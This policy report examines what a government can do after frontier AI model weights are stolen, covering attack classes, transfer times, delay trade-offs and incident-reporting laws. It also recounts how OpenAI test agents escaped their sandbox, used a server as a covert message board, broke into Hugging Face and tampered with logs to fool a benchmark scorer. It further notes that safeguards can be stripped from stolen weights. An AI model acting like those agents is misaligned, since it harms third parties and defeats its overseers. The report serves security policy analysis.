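# What government can still achieve in the hours after frontier model weights are stolen

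## How weights are stolen and when a copy can no longer be contained

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during its training. A large language model has hundreds of billions of them, and sometimes more than a trillion. They start as random values. The training program has the model guess the next word in a passage of text, compares the guess with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After many repetitions on a large amount of text, the weights encode most of what the model can do, from translating Spanish to writing software. The developer saves them as a set of files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model.

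Developers of frontier models, which are the most capable models of their time or close to it, usually keep the weight files to themselves and sell access over the internet. Weight theft is the copying of those files out of the developer's control without permission. The developer still has its own files and its service runs as before, but someone else can now run the model under whatever rules they choose, and no state can be sure of recovering every copy.

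A government that learns of such a theft can still freeze servers, secure records, warn other laboratories, work out who was responsible, impose sanctions, prosecute, or even take control of the robbed firm. Some of these steps lose most of their value within hours, while others are nearly as useful weeks later. Much depends on where the stolen copy is when the government acts.

### What the thief gets and what is still missing

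Training a frontier model takes specialised chips, a great deal of data and methods that took engineers years to develop. The weights are the product of all that spending. RAND (2024), an American research institute, gave this as its reason for focusing *Securing AI Model Weights* on the weights alone, out of the many assets an AI company owns. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who steals the weights gets the trained model without paying for the training, which someone who stole only the training data would still have to do.

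To use the weights, the thief also needs computing power, the model's architecture (the plan of how its layers fit together) and serving software, which loads the weights and passes text through them. Running the model is far cheaper than training it. RAND estimated in 2024 that it would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. An engineer can memorize the architecture, so it is harder to keep secret than the weights, and RAND thought that a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights anyway. Serving software is freely available for models whose developers publish them, but it would need some adapting for a closed model with an unusual design. None of these requirements would delay a state or a large company for long, though an individual would have real difficulty getting the chips to run the model.

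A stolen copy also lacks most of the original's safeguards. The developer's monitoring and account bans apply only on its own servers. The copy is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) argues that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove those refusals through further training, and that no known method of safety training withstands this. Bengio and colleagues likewise found safeguards much easier to remove once a user has the weights.

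*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares model weights with the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a stolen technique can remain useful across several generations of models. In that respect, know-how may be more valuable than any single model. But a thief needs chips, data and staff to apply it, whereas a weight file works as soon as the thief can load it. A weight file is also easier to trace because it has a definite size and sits on particular machines, while people can pass on a technique in conversation.

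### Distillation, open release and self-copying

News reports sometimes conflate weight theft with distillation, in which a developer queries another developer's model through ordinary or fraudulent accounts and trains its own model on the answers. The result is a different model with its own weights and some of the target's abilities. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also separates the two and considers only attackers who want the actual weights. RAND listed distillation among the ways to attack a model's weights because it was concerned with mimicry as well as copying. The narrower definition, which excludes distillation, is better for a government's first hours, because distillation involves no stolen file in transit that anyone could intercept. The developer can respond to distillation by closing accounts and limiting queries.

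In an open release, the developer chooses to let anyone download the weights, as Meta has done with its Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek with its R1 model. Nothing is stolen, but open-weight models are useful evidence about theft because they show what happens to weights after they reach the public.

The model might also copy itself to an outside server. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* lists this as a third way for weights to get out, alongside theft and deliberate publication. It would raise hard questions about what the copy might do next, but in the first hours, finding and stopping the transfer would be much the same whoever or whatever had started it. Fortune (2026) confirmed that OpenAI's test agents broke into other companies' computers in July 2026. That is a different kind of event, because an agent can act on distant machines while its weights stay where they are.

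### Attackers and security levels

RAND identified 38 ways to steal model weights and sorted them into nine groups. Some, such as using stolen passwords or exploiting unpatched software, are common in large data breaches. Others involve bribing employees, compromising suppliers or physically entering a data centre. Attackers have already used the great majority of the 38 methods against real systems, though not necessarily to steal weights.

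What matters more for a government is who is capable of what. RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same definitions in 2026:

| Class | Rough upper limit of the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
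| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; also insiders with fewer resources but real access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million, with state support | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups in their standard operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

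Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five classes. A company at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 operation but should not expect to stop an OC4 one. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. The roughly thirty experts it interviewed agreed fairly well on the lower levels but much less on the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Bengio and colleagues reported that some developers commit to securing their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which is about SL3, and that others have made no public commitment.

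Who the attacker is probably also affects how long the copy can be contained. A small criminal group has to move the weights through rented or hijacked machines, whose owners the police can contact. An intelligence service may have its own networks. If so, governments have the least time to stop copies taken by the thieves most capable of stealing frontier weights.

### The public record

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft. RAND had written in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly. The two statements are compatible because a leak need not be a theft. RAND's cases were Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024, whose leak Mistral's chief executive confirmed. Meta had given the LLaMA weights to outside researchers,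 and the public copy appears to have started with somebody who had access, though nobody has shown that an intruder stole them by breaking into Meta.

A case from October 2026 comes closer to theft, though it does not concern a frontier developer. Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs and customises AI models for other businesses, suffered two intrusions that month. The second began on October 23 at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. The intruders used the provider to reach those machines and ran an unauthorised workload there, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Greig mentions datasets and "other AI-related data" but not weights. 杨 (2026), summarising the company's notice of November 9 in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, reports that the intruders had access to unfinished model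 weights belonging to a few customers. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, also lists model weights among the affected data.

The intruders could at least access model weights, but that does not prove they took a complete, usable copy. They apparently wanted access tokens to resell, and the weights may have been incidental. Calling this the first confirmed theft of a frontier model would overstate the evidence. The case does show that weights can sit on machines well outside the company that owns them, and that a breach at a supplier's supplier can expose them. The facts also took time to come out. Fireworks detected the second intrusion on October 24, and the notice that mentioned the weights followed sixteen days later.

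The lack of confirmed thefts is decent evidence that criminals have not been selling or publishing frontier weights in the open, but it is much weaker evidence about espionage. A state that has stolen weights for its own use has strong reason to keep quiet, and the victim may not know. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public.

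### From the developer's network to the thief's storage

Containment means that no usable copy remains outside the owner's control. It is easiest to judge while the copy is still inside the developer's network. At this stage the intruder can read the weights and may have gathered them on an internal machine, but nothing has left. The company can disconnect the machine, cancel the stolen credentials and shut the outgoing connection. With luck, it can also establish that it acted in time, because terabytes of outgoing data are conspicuous. RAND counted the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender. But the proof depends on the company's traffic records, and a skilled intruder may have tampered with those. For this reason, RAND's SL4 includes logs that hardware protects from alteration.

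Much of what follows does not apply if the thief takes encrypted weights without the key, because the weights are then unusable. But ordinary hardware must decrypt the weights to run the model, so they exist in readable form in every data centre that serves it. Chips that keep data encrypted during use can reduce this exposure. In mid-2024, RAND described the technology as feasible in the near term but not ready for production, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still ranked the protection of weights against top-tier attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

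Once the transfer out begins, its length is a matter of division. Files come in bytes and connection speeds in bits per second, with eight bits to the byte, so

$$\text{time in seconds} = \frac{8 \times \text{size in bytes}}{\text{rate in bits per second}}$$

The size is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. LLaMA's largest version had 65 billion weights at two bytes each, or 130 gigabytes. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion at about one byte each, or some 670 gigabytes. Developers of closed models seldom publish such figures. RAND's description in 2024 was that frontier models were reaching terabytes and would grow substantially. Two terabytes, which would hold a trillion weights at two bytes each, is a reasonable illustration:

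| Size of the weights | 100 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 gigabytes (LLaMA) | 2.9 hours | 17 minutes | under 2 minutes |
| 670 gigabytes (DeepSeek R1) | 15 hours | 1.5 hours | 9 minutes |
| 2 terabytes (illustration) | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 10 terabytes (a larger future model) | 9 days | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |

These times assume a connection that runs at full speed without interruption. Compression can shorten them. They also run from the start of copying, which may be long before anybody notices. If the developer takes six hours to detect a two-terabyte transfer, 38 hours remain at the slowest rate in the table, and the transfer has already finished at the other two.

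While the transfer runs, the developer or a network operator along the route can cut the connection. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes, without measuring it, that part of a model is far less valuable to the attacker than the whole. This is plausible because each answer a model gives depends on calculations that run through all of its layers. Stopping the transfer is therefore worthwhile even in its last minutes. Developers can also lengthen the transfer in advance by capping how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. At a cap of 10 megabits per second, two terabytes would take eighteen and a half days. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such caps. Some thought they provided excellent protection with little effect on legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and harmed legitimate use.

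Thieves often send stolen data first to a relay server, a rented or hijacked machine that stores it until they move it elsewhere. This server gives the authorities their last good opportunity to contain the copy. It has a known location and belongs to a hosting company or an unwitting third party, who can disconnect it within minutes of deciding to, as happened in 2021 with data that hackers had stolen from the fuel company Colonial Pipeline. Moving the weights off the relay server also takes time, potentially as long as the first transfer.

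A copied file carries no record of how many times it has been copied, so investigators who freeze a relay server and find the weights on it have learned only where one copy is. To claim containment, they must also show that no other copy left the server while it was online. Their evidence for that is traffic records, which come either from a computer the thief controlled or from a host that may have kept few of them. Each further server adds doubt. Suppose investigators trace five relay servers and, for each one independently, are 95 per cent sure that no other copy left it. Their confidence that no other copy left any of the five is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 per cent, and that figure doesn't account for any server they failed to find.

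### Out of reach, in use and published

The weights then move to storage that the thief controls, after which no government can honestly promise containment. Two terabytes fit on a portable drive that costs a few hundred dollars at most. The thief can duplicate the drive without touching any network, which leaves no records for anyone to request. Police can still raid the premises if they are in a cooperative country, though there will be no raid if the storage belongs to a foreign intelligence service. A raid may well recover the only copy, but police could not tell from the raid whether another exists.

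To get anything out of the weights, the thief has to run them, and a large model needs a group of expensive chips working together. If the thief rents the chips, the defender has another chance to intervene, because the cloud company that owns them can suspend the account once someone tells it what to look for. A thief with its own data centre does not depend on a cloud company. Running the model at scale also creates more copies, because each group of chips must load its own. Shutting down one group stops the model running there but leaves the original files intact. The defender can still make the model more expensive to run until newer models overtake it and the stolen copy loses much of its value.

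Once stolen weights are published, any remaining chance of containing them is gone. In their work on open-weight models, Bengio and colleagues concluded that nobody can roll back all existing copies of weights that have been available for public download. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which is a significant barrier for casual users, but a determined person will find a copy that somebody else has saved or reposted.

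The LLaMA leak is a public example of this sequence. Meta announced the model in late February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted them on the message board 4chan as a torrent. Torrents have no central server to shut down. Each person who downloads the file also passes pieces of it to others, so the number of sources grows with demand. Meta sent takedown requests to hosting sites, which made the weights somewhat harder to find. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. By July Meta was offering the weights of the successor, Llama 2, as a free download.

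LLaMA was small by present standards, and few private individuals own the hardware to run a model fifteen times its size. That would limit who could use a published frontier model in the first weeks, but it would do little to stop people from keeping copies. Companies, universities and governments around the world already have the hardware to run such a model.

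## What makes a government action depend on speed

Four things can vary separately after a weight theft: how serious the event is, how fast a given action loses its value, whether the government can undo the action, and whether the action coerces anyone. A serious event therefore doesn't always call for fast action, and fast action doesn't always call for compulsion, though people tend to assume otherwise. For example, publication is the worst outcome of a theft, but it leaves a government with less to do urgently than a copy sitting on a relay server does.

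In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that is unusually good at exploiting flaws in software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, tested it for Anthropic, a competitor, and got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques. This was a serious event, but no government could have recalled the model, whether it acted the next day or a month later. The most useful response was probably to fix vulnerable software, which is worth starting early but takes weeks or months.

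A trivial event can also be urgent. Suppose a thief takes an old model that free models surpassed long ago. If the hosting company involved deletes its traffic logs after three days, investigators have three days to request them.

Whether an action is coercive also does not determine whether it can be reversed. A warning to another laboratory is not coercive, but the government cannot take it back once the laboratory has read it. An order to disconnect a server is coercive, but the host can reconnect the server the next day. Sanctions are coercive and only partly reversible, since a government can lift them but cannot restore the contracts the target lost in the meantime.

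An action is *time-critical* if a delay of hours or a few days destroys much of its value, and *deferrable* if it keeps most of its value after weeks of deliberation. Some actions fall in between and lose their value over several weeks. An action's classification can also change over time. Freezing a relay server is time-critical while the server holds the only stolen copy of the weights, but nearly worthless for containment after the thief has moved them.

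### A test for the value of delay

A government can compare acting now with acting later by estimating the net value of the action at each time *t*:

$$V(t) = (1 - e)\cdot B\cdot s - e\cdot C$$

Here *e* is the chance that the government is mistaken, for example about which server holds the weights or who ordered the theft. *B* is the benefit of acting correctly and at once, *s* is the share of that benefit that remains after a delay, and *C* is the harm from acting on a mistake. Deliberating lowers *e*, but the delay it causes also lowers *s*.

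The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that *e* is 0.20 on the first day and 0.05 after deliberation. Freezing a server has a benefit of 100, and the harm from a mistaken freeze is only 5 because the host can reconnect an innocent customer. But the thief is moving the data, so *s* falls to 0.25. A sanction also has a benefit of 100, but the harm from sanctioning the wrong party is 200, and *s* falls only to 0.95.

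The freeze is worth 0.80 × 100 − 0.20 × 5 = 79 now, and 0.95 × 100 × 0.25 − 0.05 × 5 = 23.5 later. The sanction is worth 0.80 × 100 − 0.20 × 200 = 40 now, and 0.95 × 100 × 0.95 − 0.05 × 200 = 80.25 later. It helps to add the value of acting late without having learned anything, with *e* still at 0.20:

| Action (invented figures) | Now | Later, nothing learned | Later, *e* down to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
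| Freezing a server | 79 | 19 | 23.5 |
| Imposing a sanction | 40 | 36 | 80.25 |

Delaying the freeze loses 60 and gains only 4.5 from what is learned in the meantime. Delaying the sanction loses 4 and gains about 44. With the same *B* and *C* for the freeze, freezing at once would be better than waiting even if the first suspicion were wrong seven times in ten.

A more serious theft does not necessarily change the better time to act. If the theft is ten times as serious, so that *B* and *C* both rise tenfold, every value in the table also rises tenfold and the better time stays the same. If only *B* rises tenfold, the sanction is worth 760 now and 892.5 later, so waiting is still better.

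### Why waiting can have a value of its own

The idea behind the test comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers whether to develop natural areas when nobody yet knows how much the environmental damage will matter. A society that leaves a valley wild this year can still build on it next year, when it may know more about what the valley is worth. If it builds now, it can't use that knowledge, because it can't restore the valley. Leaving the valley alone therefore has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. A planner who simply compares today's best estimates will miss it. Even someone who didn't mind risk and cared only about the average result would still count it.

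Waiting helps a government only if the choice is hard to undo and useful information is on its way. A sanction against a suspected state often meets both conditions, because investigators may learn much more in a few weeks and the government can't fully repair the damage of accusing the wrong state.

If the government waits for better evidence before freezing a relay server, the thief may move the weights, which can't be undone, and the evidence will come too late to use. If the government freezes the server and turns out to be wrong, the host can reconnect it. The reasoning for delaying sanctions is therefore a reason to freeze the server quickly, since waiting is cautious only when it keeps the government's options open.

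### What the test leaves out

An official in the first hour will not know *e*, and it may not fall as expected. A capable intelligence service can plant evidence that points to someone else, and weeks of investigation could then make the government more confident but no more accurate. The test also treats each action separately, although a freeze may alert the thief and make every other action more urgent. Finally, it compares acting fully now with acting fully later, though there is often an intermediate option, such as a two-day freeze that lapses unless a judge extends it.

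The formula also assumes that the government acts in the end. This is reasonable if deliberation replaces the wrong culprit with the right one, but often it will merely clear the suspect, and the government will do nothing. If the first suspicion is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and deliberation catches 16 of those errors, the government sanctions 84 targets, 4 of them wrongly, and the average value across all 100 cases is about 68. That is less than 80 but still well above 40. If *B* alone rises tenfold, however, this version gives about 752 for waiting and 760 for acting at once. This matters for the argument over emergency powers, because a large enough benefit can make even a 5 per cent loss from delay outweigh the mistakes that deliberation would prevent.

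The test accounts for coercion only through *C*, which is not really adequate. *C* adds up losses that fall on different people, so a large public benefit can obscure the ruin of a small hosting company. A high value on the test also does not give the government legal authority to compel anyone.

### How long a stolen model keeps its lead

How quickly *s* falls depends on what the action would prevent. Some actions aim to stop a thief from using the model, for instance by having a cloud company suspend the thief's account. These actions become less useful once anyone can download an equally good model for free, which recent experience suggests takes months.

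Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. For each major open-weight release, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, and the closed model it matched, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had been available for 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship releases had similar lags, including 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used a different index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

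If someone stole a new frontier model on the day of its release, and the pattern of these releases held, free models would catch up in roughly two to four months. If the lead lasted 93 days and lost value evenly, a weekend's delay in suspending a cloud account would use up about 2 per cent of that value, and a month's delay about a third. The real decline is surely less steady. Still, the model's ageing only explains why a government should act within weeks, and the reason to act within hours is that the stolen copy is moving.

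The lead seems to last longer in cybersecurity, where governments have particular reason to worry about misuse. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. It scored 160 on their index, just below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April, which scored 162. The leading closed models had since reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), who report these scores in *The Epoch Brief* for the same research group, Epoch AI, warn that some rest on only a few tests.

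*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the frontier in tests. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its tests the gap was narrowing. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber than the strongest closed American models.

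### Lost advantage and remaining danger

These gaps measure how long a thief has something that others cannot get, not how dangerous the model is. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, then months behind the frontier, could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates.

When freely downloadable models catch up with a stolen one, the thief loses an advantage, but the public may be in more danger than before because many more people have the same capability. The theft itself then makes less difference. Recovering the stolen copy would no longer protect people much, since the thief could download a substitute the same day.

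AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. It first gave the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Somebody who stole such a model in its first week would face defenders who had fixed very little. Most of the extra harm from a theft is therefore likely to come early, when attackers would otherwise be far from having a comparable model and defenders have fixed few weaknesses.

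A thief may also be able to extend the lead by training the stolen model further. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai attributed all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. A well-equipped state could do the same with stolen weights, but a criminal group that only runs the files would have more trouble.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

Raschka measures the lead from public release, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes developers using their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Adding six weeks to a public lead of two to four months gives a total lead of about three and a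 half to five and a half months.

Calendar time may also understate the difference. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, estimated from a chart that Anthropic's internal models averaged about 5 points above its public ones on the company's own capability index between late February and late September 2026. The chart came from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, but this figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

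Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that if progress is speeding up, the same number of months between internal and public models means a larger gap in ability. A stolen internal model would then be further ahead of public ones. It might also go out of date sooner if open-weight developers speed up as well. If only the closed labs speed up, the thief gets a bigger lead and keeps it longer.

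*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) includes some testimony about what such a lead is worth. The head of OpenAI's coding product said the company's Astra model was probably its biggest competitive advantage before general release, and that it had let his team bring some plans forward by six months. He was promoting his own company's product, but a rival laboratory with stolen weights would want the same kind of gain. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that staff at both companies doubted some unreleased models would ever be safe to release.

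Outsiders can check little of this. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that the abilities of the most advanced unreleased models, and the catastrophic misuse that could follow a theft, may be especially hard to assess. A government may know that someone has stolen a model's weights but still depend on the company to explain what the model can do.

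## When the government learns of a theft

A government can start responding only when somebody tells it about the theft. A court order two hours after the first phone call would be remarkably fast, but it would not contain the weights if the thief had moved them off the relay server a week earlier.

Several things have to happen before officials can act. Somebody has to notice the theft. The company has to confirm that the alert is real and that weights have left. A person with enough authority then has to decide to tell the government, and the message has to reach an agency that can do something about it. The government's delay is the sum of these steps:

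$$T = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{confirm}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{deliver}}$$

A legal deadline mostly shortens the later terms, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed.

### How long each step can take

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplements AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. In the scenario, China steals the weights of the leading American model in early 2027, and Dean expects the US government to find out within a month. He doesn't derive this estimate from past cases, so it is best read as an informed assumption. It may well be optimistic if the thief is a careful intelligence service.

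If Dean is right, the government may learn of a theft up to thirty days after it happens. By then the relay server will almost certainly be empty, and its host may have deleted the traffic logs. Suspending a cloud account that runs the stolen model would still do some good.

A slow theft is easier to hide than a four-hour burst, but it gives the defender more time to respond. Dean uses two terabytes a month as a rough rate for stealing weights, which requires a connection of only about 6 megabits per second. If the company notices a month-long theft on day 20, a third of the file has not yet been copied out.

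A company can detect an intrusion before it understands what happened. Fireworks AI, for example, first mentioned model weights sixteen days after detecting its second intrusion. It may have spent some of that time finding out what the intruders had reached and some deciding what to say, but outsiders usually can't tell how much went to each.

The decision to report can add far more than sixteen days. In April 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system but didn't take weights. The Blaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023*, which relays New York Times reporting, says that executives kept the breach from the public because the hacker had not reached information about customers or partners. They assumed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and the company did not inform the FBI at the time. The company in effect made its own attribution and relied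 on it to decide that the government needn't know, although the government was much better placed to check it.

The government may learn of a theft before the developer does, for example if an intelligence agency sees the stolen files on a foreign network. The agency then has to decide whether it can warn the company without revealing how it knows.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

No publicly known weight theft has a timeline detailed enough to measure these delays. The best substitute is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, for which OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published dates. Agents running on OpenAI's models took credentials, source code and some private data from Hugging Face. It was not a weight theft, because the models stayed on OpenAI's machines.

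OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model for internal use only, on a benchmark called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. They escaped through flaws in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, and then went after Hugging Face because they expected it to hold material relevant to the test. The following dates come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026):

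| Date | Event | Days from the start of the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | An OpenAI monitoring tool flags agents scanning the research network; on-call staff let the test continue | 14 before |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that somebody has administrator access to its Artifactory server, and takes the server offline | 6 before |
| July 8 | After OpenAI rebuilds the server and resumes testing, agents reach the internet | 3 before |
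| July 11 | Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's production servers | 0 |
| July 13 | The intrusion ends | 2 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement | 5 |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected | 6 |
| July 19 | A new alert at OpenAI, about activity on its own systems | 8 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | 9 |
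| July 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | 10 |

Hugging Face did not say exactly when it detected the intrusion. In its post of Thursday, July 16, it wrote "earlier this week" and described an intruder moving through its systems over a weekend. That puts detection between Monday, July 13, and Wednesday, July 15, two to four days after the intrusion began. Monday is the most likely date because the intrusion ended that day and OpenAI (2026), in its statement of July 21, credited Hugging Face with stopping it.

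Press reports of the gap differ, mostly because they count from or to different days. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) counts from the weekend of the intrusion. According to Security Affairs' *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected*, Reuters put the gap at nine days and reported that the two companies first discussed the matter around July 20. OpenAI's account adds the contact on July 17, but OpenAI was then asking as a possible victim. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI didn't know of the breach until a week after it happened, which fits a count from July 13.

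Nearly all of the delay was in noticing and understanding what had happened. By its own account, OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, so these figures don't mean that it knew for nine or ten days and kept quiet. The first alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later.

OpenAI had noticed several early signals. The alert of June 27 led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 responders found an unauthorised administrator-level account on the same server. They fixed the flaws they knew of, reported one to the software's maker and restarted the cyber tests on July 7. The agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had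 not understood what the message board meant. The company has acknowledged that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. OpenAI took 23 days from the first alert to understand what was happening.

The government first heard of the breach from the victim, Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), again relaying Reuters, reports that OpenAI noticed its agents' hacking spree only after the FBI had been told of the breach. Hugging Face could not say who was behind it, or even which model the intruder was running. For several days, then, the authorities had a report with no culprit, and the company with the best evidence hadn't realised it was involved. Legislators were still asking for basic facts on July 31, when House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI to request a briefing. *The OpenAI/Hugging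 Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggested that Congress ask whether OpenAI had any protocol for telling law enforcement or the government about such an event.

A weight theft might be discovered sooner than this, because the files are large and developers guard weights more closely than test environments. It might also take longer, because a foreign intelligence service would be trying to fool the security team. The agents did tamper with logs, but METR and Redwood Research, which analysed the incident at OpenAI's request, told Forlini that this was meant to fool the benchmark's automated scorer.

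Hugging Face acted quickly, but the same speed would be too slow to stop many transfers. Suppose a thief had started copying two terabytes of weights at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11, when the agents first extracted data. At one gigabit per second, the copy would have finished shortly after nine that morning. At a tenth of that speed, it would have finished early on Monday, around the earliest time Hugging Face could have detected the intrusion. One of the company's fixes was to have serious alerts page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

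### Who has to report what, and how fast

Several laws and codes require companies to report incidents like this. Two of them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, apply specifically to developers of frontier AI models. The California terms below follow the statute as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York terms follow the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), with definitions from its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

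| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", which includes weight theft that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | The same | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | An office within the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, as in California |
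| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | A serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying out of model weights | 5 days from becoming aware | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| CIRCIA, the US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident at a company that the rule covers | 72 hours from a reasonable belief, once a final rule is in force | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency |
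| Form 8-K, Item 1.05, under US securities law | A cyber incident that a listed company judges material to investors | 4 business days from that judgment | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the public |

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 and the first two states' laws define a critical safety incident in identical terms.

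No deadline in the table runs from the theft itself. California's starts at discovery. New York's can start before the developer is certain, once it has facts that would support a reasonable belief, so it can't postpone the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. The securities deadline starts only when the company decides that the incident is material. The SEC requires that decision without unreasonable delay, which still leaves the company some discretion over timing. A company that decides on a Friday has until the following Thursday to file.

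CIRCIA depends on a rule that Congress told CISA to write. CISA proposed one in April 2024 and later postponed the final version to May 2026. The proposal would cover most larger companies in sixteen sectors, including information technology, so a big AI developer would probably fall under it. It would also require companies to report a substantial loss of confidentiality, a description that fits weight theft well.

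The securities rule applies only to listed developers, which include Google's parent company, Meta and, since its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic. It is the only rule in the table under which the report itself is public, which is a problem when the stolen copy is still on a relay server, because the thief can read the filing too. Companies may leave out technical details that would hamper their response, and they may delay the filing if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. A company has to tell the Justice Department about the theft before it can get that delay, so the rule may encourage an early private call.

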